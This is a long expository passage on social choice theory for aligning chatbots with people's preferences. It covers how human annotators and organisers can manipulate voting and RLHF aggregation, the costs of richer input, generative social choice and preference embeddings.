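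Many important choices about a chatbot may be clear enough to make without a precise unit for comparing people's scores. For example, a developer can see that a dangerous medical error in one response matters more than a slight lack of polish in the other. Near ties where nobody cares much about the outcome are also easy, because a wrong choice does little harm.

Cases are hard when a few people report a strong preference, many report a weak one, and the methods disagree. Better questionnaires may not resolve these cases. Even if Ana and Ben both used the slider perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whether people who care about everything should have more influence than people who care about one thing. The developer could ask participants to answer that question before they score anything, and publish the answer as part of the rule. Where a single policy isn't necessary, it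 could let users choose between the responses.

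## How each added input can be manipulated

A developer that publishes its rule in advance also shows participants how to exploit it. Someone who knows that the developer will add up scores can work out which scores would help her favourite response most, whether or not she believes them. Participants can gain by misreporting a ranking too, although defenders of rankings often cite manipulation as a reason not to collect scores.

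In the delicate question, the Borda rule gives the direct answer 120 points, the cautious answer 100 and the refusal 80. The direct answer wins, which is the last choice of the forty people who most want a refusal. They can get their second choice instead by moving the cautious answer from second place to first. If all forty do this, the cautious answer wins by 140 points to 120, though twenty-one of them would be enough.

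In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem affects nearly all rules that use people's rankings to pick one option without using chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states that under any such rule, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one person always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes, or there are at most two possible outcomes.

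The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. It concerns rules that can return any of three or more options and under which nobody can gain by misreporting.

1. If A wins and a participant changes her ranking without moving anything from below A to above it, A must still win. Suppose B won instead. If she originally preferred B to A, she could have gained by submitting the new ranking earlier. If she preferred A to B, she still does, and she can now gain by submitting the old one.
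2. With a little more work, step 1 implies that A or B wins whenever everyone puts those two options in the top two places. Which of them wins depends only on who prefers A to B.
3. These pairwise results form a collective ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions of independence and Pareto. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator, and the dictator's favourite always wins.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general result, which covers every procedure that doesn't involve chance, whatever form people's input takes. Scores, grades, approvals and rankings are therefore equally open to manipulation in principle, but in practice they differ in how far a false answer can move the result.

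### Choosing by lottery

A language model can answer the same question in different ways, so a developer could leave part of the choice to chance. Gibbard describes two lotteries in which nobody gains by lying. In the first, the organiser draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the second, the organiser draws two options at random and adopts the one that the majority of ballots favour. The table shows what each lottery would produce for the delicate question.

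| | Direct | Cautious | Refusal | Expected total, case I | Expected total, case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one ballot | 60% | 0% | 40% | 52 | 52 |
| Draw two options | 67% | 33% | 0% | 70 | 43 |

The best achievable totals are 90 and 60, so ensuring honesty here means accepting much lower totals. Gibbard calls these lotteries unattractive, but he proves that every strategy-proof lottery based on rankings is a mixture of rules much like them. Each rule in the mixture either depends on only one person's ballot or chooses from a fixed pair of options. If the lottery must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorship remains, in which each person has a fixed chance of making the choice alone.

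Letting people report how strongly they prefer each option does not help prevent manipulation. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simplified proof of an unpublished theorem by Aanund Hylland about rules that take each participant's utility for every option and produce a lottery over the options. If nobody can gain by lying, and an option that is everyone's favourite always wins, the rule must be a random dictatorship, which uses only people's first choices.

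The proof starts with two people. Ana likes A best, while Ben likes C best and A almost as much. Ben could make A certain by calling it his favourite, so reporting honestly must leave him almost as well off as A would. Nearly all the probability must therefore go to A and C. The rest of the proof shows that the split between A and C cannot depend on how strongly Ana or Ben feels.

Random dictatorship never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a thousand people each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which has no chance of winning. They also show that other strategy-proof rules exist if people cannot notice utility differences below a certain size, but these rules approach random dictatorship as that size shrinks toward zero.

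### Exaggerated scores

In case I, everyone values the cautious answer at 0.9. The sixty people who slightly prefer the direct answer can change the result by scoring the cautious one at 0.

| Sum of scores in case I | Direct | Cautious | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| The sixty score the cautious answer at 0 | 60 | 36 | 40 |

The direct answer now wins. Each of the sixty gains 0.1 and each of the other forty loses 0.9. The forty cannot prevent this by exaggerating too, because even perfect scores from all of them would give the cautious answer only 40. The same tactic works under approval voting. If the sixty withhold approval from the cautious answer, the totals are 60, 40 and 40.

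Changing the winner this way takes at least 34 people, but under maximin, which judges each option by its worst-off person, one person can remove the cautious answer's advantage by giving it a score of 0. All three options are then tied. Leximin would break the tie in favour of the cautious answer, because only one person gives that answer a 0.

A developer can limit exaggeration by taking the median of participants' ratings instead of the mean. Suppose three participants rate a response 3, 6 and 6, for a mean of 5. The first participant thinks this is too high, so she reports 0 and brings the mean down to 4. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0.

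The median is strategy-proof if each participant's preferences about the collective rating are single-peaked, with her own rating as the peak. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules under this assumption in which participants report only their favourite point. He showed that every such rule that is strategy-proof, treats people alike and respects unanimous preferences takes the median of the reports, sometimes after adding fixed ballots chosen by the designer. With three participants, for example, two fixed ballots at the bottom of the scale make the result equal to the lowest participant's rating.

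*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a general test that helps explain the difference between the mean and the median. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when other people's reports determine a menu of outcomes for each participant, and an honest report gets her the outcome she likes best on that menu. If two people rate a response 4 and 8, a third can move the median anywhere between those numbers, and her honest rating gives her the closest available point. With the mean, if the other two both report 6, someone who thinks the response deserves 3 gets a result of 5 by reporting honestly, but can bring it down to 4 by reporting 0.

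The assumption often fails when a developer uses ratings to choose between responses. Suppose one of three participants rates response X at 6 and response Y at 7. The other two rate X at 4 and 8, and both rate Y at 5. X wins, with a median of 6 to Y's 5. If the first participant reports 0 for X instead, its median falls to 4 and Y wins. She cared about which response won, not about giving X an accurate rating. Majority judgment can be manipulated in the same way.

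The developer also can't make the assumption true by rejecting rankings that violate it. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that this just forces people to misreport.

### False comparisons

An annotator can hardly exaggerate in a single comparison of two responses, but one who judges many pairs can create a false pattern. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. One annotator, Ana, cares only about detail, and the other, Ben, cares only about warmth.

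| | Detail | Warmth | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

X has the larger total, but Ana can change the outcome without reporting any numbers. She can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, for instance by picking the colder of two equally detailed responses. The developer then infers that X is worth 0 to her and Y is worth 0.75. Y now appears to have the larger total, so Ana gets the option she prefers and Ben gets nothing.

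Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by faking a strong preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. Strategy-proof methods prevent all such manipulation, but with k annotators, none can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data the developer collects. The proof reduces the problem to voting and then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, so in the worst cases one annotator dictates a result that everyone else disagrees with, or the method only chooses between two fixed options that nobody wants.

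Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that allows a small incentive to lie:

1. Estimate how much each annotator cares about each feature, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. Take the median across annotators for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

If a third annotator, Carla, shares Ben's tastes, Ana can't change the median weight on warmth by lying. The upper bound on what anyone can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. One part of the upper bound on lost welfare shrinks as more people take part, but another part grows unless each person also judges many more pairs.

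The guarantee assumes that a model can vary every feature independently, which seems doubtful for features such as detail and brevity. The developer must also know which annotator made each comparison.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes honest reporting easier to achieve by considering only choices between two responses. Participants vote on each choice, and gaining a vote never makes a response less likely. The paper assumes that a person's welfare adds up across the choices, so she can do no better than vote for the response she prefers each time. The paper also shows that a single AI model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate model for each person.

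In this setting, even ordinary RLHF becomes strategy-proof as annotators' choices become perfectly consistent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that annotators can gain by misreporting because RLHF resembles the Borda rule, but the two results assume different uses of the data. The strategy-proofness result assumes that the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities it learned, on the same kinds of questions as in training. The Borda result concerns a ranking of many responses, where a judgment about one pair can affect the order of another pair. Developers usually train models to favour high-scoring responses, so the Borda result seems closer to practice.

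Random dictatorship can also lose nearly all the achievable welfare when a large majority has a weak preference and a small minority has a strong opposite one. The paper found only limited losses in its data on real preferences. In the data on model responses, from 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship still left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have.

### False premises and insincere reasons

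Asking participants for reasons gives them more ways to misreport, such as denying a premise they accept, as participant 2 could in the doctrinal paradox. Dietrich and List (2007) call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group on a statement can change the group's judgment to match hers by misreporting her own judgments. They proved that a rule avoids this only if the group's judgment on each statement depends solely on what people think of that statement, and extra support for an accepted statement never causes the group to reject it.

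When the statements are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship meets these conditions while always giving consistent and complete judgments. The three statements in the paradox also allow a rule that accepts a statement only when everyone does. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but any one participant can make the model refuse.

Whether people want to lie depends on what they care about. Someone who cares only about the model's behaviour has no reason to lie when the group votes directly on that behaviour, while someone who wants the group to get the reasons right has no reason to lie in a vote on the premises. If everyone cares only about behaviour, those who want a refusal will deny both premises. Dietrich and List show that voting on the premises then leads to the same decision as voting on the behaviour, so a developer who collects reasons learns only how people would have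 voted on the conclusion.

Written reasons are easy to fake because the developer cannot observe participants' motives. A participant who has religious grounds for wanting a chatbot to refuse a question may write instead that it would get the facts wrong, especially if the developer has announced that it will discard intolerant preferences. But giving a false reason carries a risk that reporting only a ranking does not. If the developer applies the reason to other questions, or releases a more accurate model, it may support direct answers that she opposes.

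Participants may also misrepresent themselves. In the earlier example of an unrepresentative pool, each annotator over forty had four times the influence of each younger one, so a younger annotator could gain influence by lying about her age. A rule that favours the worst-off rewards people for exaggerating their hardships, and one that treats fast answers as strong preferences rewards people for clicking quickly. Facts that the developer can check, such as how accurately a chatbot answers in each language, are harder for participants to fake, but relying on them leaves more power with the developer.

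### Control of the agenda and the briefing

In a deliberative forum, the organiser usually has more opportunity to manipulate the outcome than any participant. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the group votes on two options at a time, dropping the loser. If the organiser puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. By choosing the order of votes, the organiser can produce any of the three results even if everyone votes honestly.

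An organiser's power to influence the result through the voting order disappears if discussion gives people single-peaked preferences, because one option then beats every other and wins in any order. Discussion therefore offers some protection against this power, but not against an organiser who leaves an option off the list or chooses one-sided experts. Publishing the briefing and letting opponents help write it are better defences against those tactics than a different counting rule.

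Participants can manipulate a discussion too. Someone may keep quiet about a fact that hurts her side, or pretend to be undecided so that her eventual agreement seems more persuasive. She has more influence over the ten people in her discussion group than over a poll of thousands, though the others can question her. With an AI mediator such as the Habermas machine, she could overstate her opinion to try to draw the drafts toward it, but the group's vote on the drafts limits what she can achieve.

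### False identities

Strategy-proofness theorems take the list of participants as given. Online, one person may control many accounts, and then honesty matters less than how the developer decides who may take part. Even majority voting on two options, which gives voters no reason to lie, fails if someone can vote a thousand times.

In 2021, the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator in a 2017 public consultation on net neutrality were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. Language models make such campaigns harder to spot because they can give every comment its own wording and a plausible life story, so removing near-identical comments would miss most of the fake ones.

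Rules that protect minorities can be especially vulnerable to manipulation. The formula behind Anthropic's public constitution multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, so a statement with 90 percent support in each of two groups scores 0.81 and is included. If fake accounts formed a third group with 10 percent support, the score would fall to 0.081. A small bloc could therefore keep out a popular statement if the algorithm classified it as a separate group.

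Random sampling is the strongest defence, because an organiser who chooses whom to invite can ignore volunteers and newly created accounts. It works less well if the organiser draws from an online panel that already contains fake members, or if many invitees decline and those with an agenda accept. Checking identities helps against fake accounts but may put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Neither measure stops a real participant from copying a language model's answers.

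### Payments and quadratic voting

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms to fine-tuning. These mechanisms charge each participant for the loss that her report causes others.

Suppose response X is worth £5 more to Ana than Y is, while Y is worth £2 more to Ben. X wins, and Ana pays the £2 that Ben loses. If Ben claims that Y is worth £6 more to him, Y wins, but he must pay the £5 that Ana loses, which is £3 more than he gains. This payment rule avoids Gibbard's theorem by assuming that everyone values money in the same simple way, whatever the model does.

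The scheme can fail when people collude. Two participants who each claim that Y is worth £1,000 will get Y and pay nothing, because Y would still win if either report were removed. One person with two accounts can do the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a developer that charged for influence would also give rich participants an advantage.

Other schemes reward participants for informative answers. Under output agreement, two people earn a bonus if their answers match. This encourages care when a question has an obvious answer, but it also encourages people with unusual opinions to say what they expect others to say. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, instead rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If people predicted that 20 percent of participants would choose refusal and 30 percent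 do, those who chose it earn a bonus despite being in the minority. Under certain assumptions about how people form their predictions, answering honestly is the best way to earn the bonus as long as everyone else is honest. But a small bonus may not matter to someone determined to change how a chatbot treats abortion.

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes with money or with a budget of credits. Casting v votes costs v² credits, so 1 vote costs 1 credit and 9 votes cost 81. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so the number people buy reflects how much they care. In case I, each of the forty might buy 9 votes for the cautious answer and each of the sixty might buy 1 for the direct answer, so the cautious answer would win by 360 to 60. In case II the sixty care more, and the direct answer would win by 540 to 40.

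Quadratic voting works only if participants value credits equally and think each vote has the same chance of changing the result. It also rewards people for splitting their votes between accounts. Ten votes cost 100 credits from one account, but only 10 in total if one is cast from each of ten accounts. A developer who uses it therefore needs much better identity checks than one who pays annotators to compare responses.

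### Strategic answers that raise welfare

Some manipulation may improve the result. Under the Borda rule, the forty people can make the cautious answer win by falsely ranking it first. In case I, this raises total welfare from 60 to 90. The sixty could retaliate by ranking the cautious answer last, but they would gain only 0.1 each. They would also risk letting refusal win, with 140 points, if the forty ranked honestly.

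In case II, the same lie by the forty would lower total welfare from 60 to 10. But each of the forty would gain only 0.1, and the sixty would have a strong reason to stop them. If lying takes effort or carries risks, people are likely to lie more when they care more about the outcome, so false rankings can contain information about strength of preference that honest rankings leave out.

Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015) that this is typical. In his simulations, strategic voting made the option with the highest total utility win more often under every common voting rule he had studied. Options with broad support tended to attract more strategic votes than options with passionate supporters but many opponents. The simulations used randomly generated preferences, and Lehtinen admits that a common way of generating them probably creates more opportunities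 for strategic voting than real elections do.

His argument gives less support to adding up scores. He expects strategic voters to give their favourite the highest score and everything else the lowest, which removes most of the information the scores were supposed to provide. In case I, the sixty make the direct answer win by scoring this way.

Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of strategic voting that may not show up in a count of good outcomes. A popular option may lose because everyone expects it to, and nobody will then find out how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain influence over the rest, and people waste effort calculating how to vote. The loss of information matters more in AI training than in an election, because a reward model also uses people's answers to predict what they would want on other prompts. The forty may get a better answer to the delicate question by pretending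 to love caution, but the developer may then make the model too cautious elsewhere.

### How much participants manipulate

One participant usually gains little by lying. When a thousand people score a response from 0 to 100, one false score moves the average by at most 0.1 points. Paid annotators may never use the finished model and rarely know how the developer will combine their answers. A liar has much more influence when only three people judge each prompt and the developer keeps the majority answer, because she decides the result whenever the other two disagree.

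Some voting rules also make manipulation hard to calculate. Conitzer and Walsh describe a quick method for manipulating the Borda rule. A voter puts the option she wants to win first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating it. But for instant runoff, no known method quickly finds a successful lie in every large election, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. This is a weak defence because it applies to the hardest cases, and many real elections may be easy to manipulate. Keeping the rule secret would make manipulation harder, but participants who are meant to have authority over the decision can reasonably ask how the developer will count their answers.

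Careless or unstable answers may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent answers tended to push results in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that the remaining annotators were honest, since people can lie consistently, and removing inconsistent annotators may even give campaigners more influence.

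Nobody has established how often participants in AI exercises misreport on purpose. Lehtinen notes that researchers disagree about how common strategic voting is even in political elections, which they have studied for far longer, though some find a good deal of it. A developer could test for misreporting by telling a random half of its participants how it will combine their answers. If that half gave more extreme scores or different reasons than the rest, the developer would learn roughly how much its rule encourages people to misreport. The test would not detect an organised campaign that had worked out the rule for itself.

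## What it costs to collect, compute and interpret richer input

Most ways of getting better guidance take more time or money. For example, telling a random half of the participants how their answers will count requires a bigger sample. One measure of how much information participants must supply is the number of bits in an answer, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. The table assumes ten options.

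| What the participant reports | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two options is better | 2 | 1 |
| Her favourite | 10 | 3.3 |
| Which options she accepts | 1,024 | 10 |
| A full ranking | 3,628,800 | 22 |
| A score from 0 to 100 for each option | About 10^20 | 67 |

*Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) treats the number of bits in a person's input as a conceptual measure of mental effort, but the two match only loosely. Scoring ten responses with sliders may take less thought than ranking them, even though the scores contain three times as many bits. Comparing two long medical answers produces only one bit but still requires reading both.

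### How much a voting rule needs to know

An organiser who asks questions in stages can often find the winner without collecting full rankings. The communication complexity of a voting rule is the number of bits that participants must send in the worst case when the organiser asks the most efficient series of questions. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) gives this number for most familiar rules. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (De Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) settles a case that had been open for two decades.

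| Rule | With n participants and m options, bits grow in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Plurality | n × log m |
| Instant runoff | n × (log m)² |
| Bucklin, voting trees | n × m |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | n × m × log m |

Instant runoff requires little input from participants because the organiser can begin by asking only for their favourites. When an option drops out, only its supporters answer again, naming their favourite among the remaining options. The option that drops out has the fewest supporters, so with ten options at most a tenth of participants answer again after the first round, at most a ninth after the second, and so on. This adds up to at most about 6 bits per participant on average, compared with 22 for a full ranking.

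De Panafieu and his co-authors construct a huge family of profiles that all elect the same candidate, to show that no cleverer questions would do much better. For any two of these profiles, some mixture of their ballots elects someone else. If participants sent identical messages in both profiles, they would send those messages in the mixture too, and the organiser would announce the wrong winner. Each profile therefore needs its own messages, and the size of the family determines how many bits are needed. With single-peaked preferences, instant runoff needs only about as many bits as plurality.

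Finding the exact Borda result requires full rankings in the worst case, but an estimate is good enough, and ordinary reward learning can produce one from one-bit answers. If a thousand people each compare a response with another chosen at random, the developer learns the first response's win rate to within about three percentage points.

### What extra bits buy

A winner that is easy to compute can still be a poor choice. Mandal and colleagues measure this risk by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best possible total welfare and the total a rule achieves, and ask how low it can go with a given number of bits. They assume that each participant's utilities add up to 1. Among rules that don't use randomness, full rankings do no better than plurality, whose distortion grows with the square of the number of options. Collecting a full ranking (22 bits) instead of a plurality vote (3.3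 bits) therefore adds little protection against the worst case.

Rough information about strength of preference reduces distortion more. In one of their methods, a participant names her top few options and places each in a bracket. With ten options, three favourites and five brackets, an answer takes about 14 bits. The boundaries between brackets are at utilities of roughly 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, so the brackets capture large differences and ignore small ones. The developer gives each favourite the highest utility in its bracket, gives every other option zero, and picks the option with the largest total. Distortion then grows with the number of options to the power 1.5 instead of 2, and naming more favourites lowers it further. However, the participant has to know roughly what share of her total utility each favourite represents, which is harder than it looks.

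*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that, ignoring logarithmic factors, any such method needs about m/d bits per participant to guarantee a distortion of d with m options if the questions are fixed. It needs about m/d³ if the organiser draws the questions at random, for example by asking about a random subset of the options. With a thousand options and a target distortion of 5, fixed questions take about 200 bits per participant and random ones about 8. The advantage of random questions shrinks as the target approaches 1, because participants must then reveal a good deal about nearly every option either way.

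Some theorists instead assume that people and options are points in a space, and that a person's dissatisfaction with an option is the distance between them. Even then, *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that a method that doesn't use randomness needs at least n/2 bits in total to guarantee a distortion of 3. If too few people answer, everyone who didn't answer may prefer the option that lost.

A lottery needs input from far fewer people. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) describes Random Referee, which asks two randomly chosen people for their favourites and lets a third choose between them. It performs well on average in this setting, however many people there are. Like a random dictatorship, it would never pick the cautious answer to the delicate question. It would give the direct answer about 65 percent of the time and otherwise refuse.

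### Participants' time

Strength of preference takes little extra time to collect. The labelers who put a price on better responses needed only slightly longer than when they simply chose. Written opinions take much longer. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) asked 100 Americans to explain their views on abortion, and the median participant spent 26 minutes writing. An annotator who takes a minute per comparison could judge 26 pairs of responses in that time.

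De Panafieu and colleagues warn that people who face too many questions may give up or answer carelessly. Asking in stages reduces the number of answers, but participants have to be available whenever their favourite drops out. A developer running a survey over several days may find it easier to ask for the whole ranking at once.

People may also be unable to decide. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which participants became indecisive when their answers had moral implications. A comparison that forces a choice hides this indecision. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting each participant choose a format, such as a partial ranking, a range like "between 7 and 9", or a comment. This makes answering easier, but the developer then has to combine answers in different formats.

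Every demanding format also loses some people, and Meta's 2023 forum lost most of those it invited. Fish and colleagues removed a few participants who had submitted text written by a language model or made almost no effort. This filter is sensible in a study of people's own opinions, but it could also exclude someone who uses a model because she finds writing difficult.

### Rules that are hard to compute

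Some rules require heavy computation instead. The Kemeny rule chooses the collective ranking that agrees with as many of the participants' pairwise preferences as possible. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses, which have only 24 possible rankings. Ten responses have 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly, but a hundred have about 10^158. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, the Kemeny ranking follows them, so the search is needed only among options in a cycle.

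Judgment aggregation has similar problems. Voting on the premises requires only counting and some logic. Finding the consistent set of judgments closest to what participants said is much harder, because even twenty yes-or-no statements allow about a million combinations. The 275 statements in Anthropic's public vote would allow far too many to list. But most statements about chatbots have few strict logical links, and a developer can decide unconnected statements separately. At the sizes AI exercises have used, computing the winner rarely stops a developer from adopting a rule, and making sense of what people wrote is a bigger obstacle.

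### From comments to scores

Comments contain more information than any format in the first table, and language models have made them usable. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for building text processing into collective decisions. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) studies text as a preference format in its own right, on the grounds that people form preferences more about the features of things than about the things themselves.

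To correct an unrepresentative pool, Conitzer and colleagues propose a scheme that begins with an interpretation model. Suppose a participant reads the three answers to the delicate question and comments, "Give the facts, but tell people to ask a pharmacist." The model receives the question, all three answers, her comment, some facts about her and the answer it has to score. It might return 6 for the direct answer, 9 for the cautious one and 1 for the refusal. These ratings help train a second model to predict ratings without a comment.

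The second model treats the first one's output as the participant's own opinion, so any misreading becomes training data. Giving the model facts about the participant adds another risk. People from different countries may mean different things by "it's fine", and a model given the participant's country could allow for that, but it could also replace what she wrote with a stereotype. A developer can test for this by changing the country while keeping the comment the same, and can measure ordinary misreadings by running the model on comments from people who also gave scores and comparing the results.

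### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues use language models to create options as well as to interpret opinions. The Brexit referendum offered voters two options, and an intermediate one that was not on the ballot could not win however many people would have liked it. In generative social choice, any statement that someone could write is a possible option. The procedure reaches these options through two kinds of query to a language model:

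- A discriminative query predicts how highly a given participant would rate a given statement.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and looks for the statement with the highest possible r-th best rating in the group. If r is 20, the aim is a statement that at least 20 members like as much as possible.

Suppose the developer wants five statements to represent 100 people. Under the procedure, the developer asks for a statement that 20 people will like, assigns it to the 20 who like it most, and removes those people from the pool. The developer then repeats this with the rest.

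If the queries are perfect, the result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 people can all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. If such a group existed, all 20 members would have been available just before the first of them was removed, so the generative query would have found a statement that 20 people rated at or above that level. The first member removed was therefore assigned a statement they rated at or above that level, which contradicts the assumption.

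The argument uses only the order of the ratings, but it assumes a shared scale of grades, on which one person's "excellently" is the same level as another's.

A prompt can hold only so much text, so a generative query may not cover every participant. Fish and colleagues prove that if a query can cover only an eighth of them, any procedure with this guarantee needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. These worst cases are contrived because each small group has its own statement that appeals to nobody else. When opinions have limited structure, random samples of participants are enough, and their size does not depend on how many people take part.

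### How well the queries work

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on the 100 people who wrote about abortion. Participants also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted each rating from the participant's text and other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and it correctly ordered 86.7 percent of pairs of unequal ratings. The model was poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had the model write the statements.

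A new sample of 100 Americans then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average match, and 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For comparison, five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the original texts satisfied 78 people, so the elaborate procedure helped only modestly. The people who wrote the texts never saw the statements.

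The guarantee weakens when the queries return inaccurate results, and *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) calculates by how much. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than one point, and a generated statement always gets at least 80 percent of the support that the best statement would. The procedure then rules out only larger and more serious failures, in which 25 people would all give some statement the top rating of 6 but all rate their own statements below 4. The paper also proves that no procedure can handle errors in predicted ratings better. GPT-4o's 0.93 was an average, but the theorem depends on the largest error, which could be several points. Better models would strengthen the guarantee without changing the procedure.

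Boehmer and colleagues also limit the total length of the statements, so that nine people who agree get nine times as much space as one who doesn't. They tested this version on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They measured unfairness by the share of other possible statements that would have given a large enough group grounds for complaint. This share was 5 to 19 percent for their procedure and 13 to 65 percent for a single prompt asking for a proportional summary. Asking a model to summarise fairly therefore seems unreliable. But GPT-4o predicted the ratings used in this evaluation as well as those used inside the procedure, with a different prompt for each, and the two sets of predictions correlated only weakly.

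### Finding one statement for everyone

Five statements can describe a divided public, but a developer may need a single policy. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) looks for one statement that no large minority has strong grounds to reject. It extends a veto principle like Dong and colleagues' to an unlimited supply of statements from a source such as a language model. A group can block a statement only if its members all prefer a large enough share of the statements the source would produce. Whoever chooses the model therefore also affects how much each group can block.

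The method collects a set of statements, then picks participants at random, each of whom removes the statement she likes least. The last statement left wins. The theory allows a little slack, which makes blocking harder. To be 95 percent sure of keeping that slack within ten percentage points, the formula requires about 10,800 statements, regardless of population size. The first participant would have to find her least favourite among all of them. Comparing every pair would take about 58 million comparisons, so in practice a model would have to answer for people.

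Much smaller numbers were enough in simulations. For each of six political topics, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini simulated 100 people, who each wrote a statement and ranked all the others. The selection methods were given only 20 people and 20 statements. The table gives results for abortion. Each score is the slack needed to protect the chosen statement from every block, so zero is best.

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
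|---|---|---|
| A veto rule | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A model that knew only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| A model that read the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| A model that read descriptions of the 20 people | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| At random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The model wrote good compromises for a mixed population. For conservatives, it did worse than a random choice unless it had descriptions of the people, even after reading 20 of their statements. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because training aligns models to the general population. The gap was smaller on the other topics. No real people took part, so the experiment shows how a model writes for conservatives simulated by another model. Still, a developer who asks a model to summarise an unusual community's opinions should worry that the summary will shift toward those of the general population.

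Among ordinary voting rules, Borda came closest to the veto rule in the mixed populations. On abortion, the Schulze method, which the Habermas machine uses, needed about 13 times as much slack as the veto rule. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics.

### Similar words, opposite opinions

Many systems for processing comments rely on embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that this closeness is a poor guide to agreement. In one example, a comment states that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing two words reverses both claims, yet a standard embedding rates the reversed version as more similar to the original (0.87) than a paraphrase that keeps the opinion (0.82). Weighting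 near-duplicate responses by distance therefore risks treating opposing opinions as near-duplicates.

Researchers tested embeddings on 11 online deliberation datasets with 1,462 participants. Each test compared a participant's own text with two statements she had rated, and an embedding was correct if it placed the statement she preferred closer to her text. The researchers also built 875 hard cases, in which one statement copied the participant's wording but reversed her opinion, and the other expressed her opinion in different words.

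| Method | Real data | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard embedding | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| The same, retrained on artificial hard cases | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| The same, adjusted using votes on each topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

Three other widely used embeddings got only 6 to 27 percent of the hard cases right, so they usually placed people next to their opponents. Retraining fixed much of this but barely improved results on real data, where people who agree often use similar words anyway. Votes on the topic helped far more, and about 50 labelled comparisons were enough to beat the retrained embedding. A developer who collects comments therefore has good reason to ask for a few votes as well, since votes are easier to collect and a few can correct a model's reading of the comments.

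Even the best method gets more than a fifth of the real comparisons wrong. Blair and colleagues say that such embeddings can help bring out a range of views but should not be the basis for binding decisions.

### Checking the model's reading

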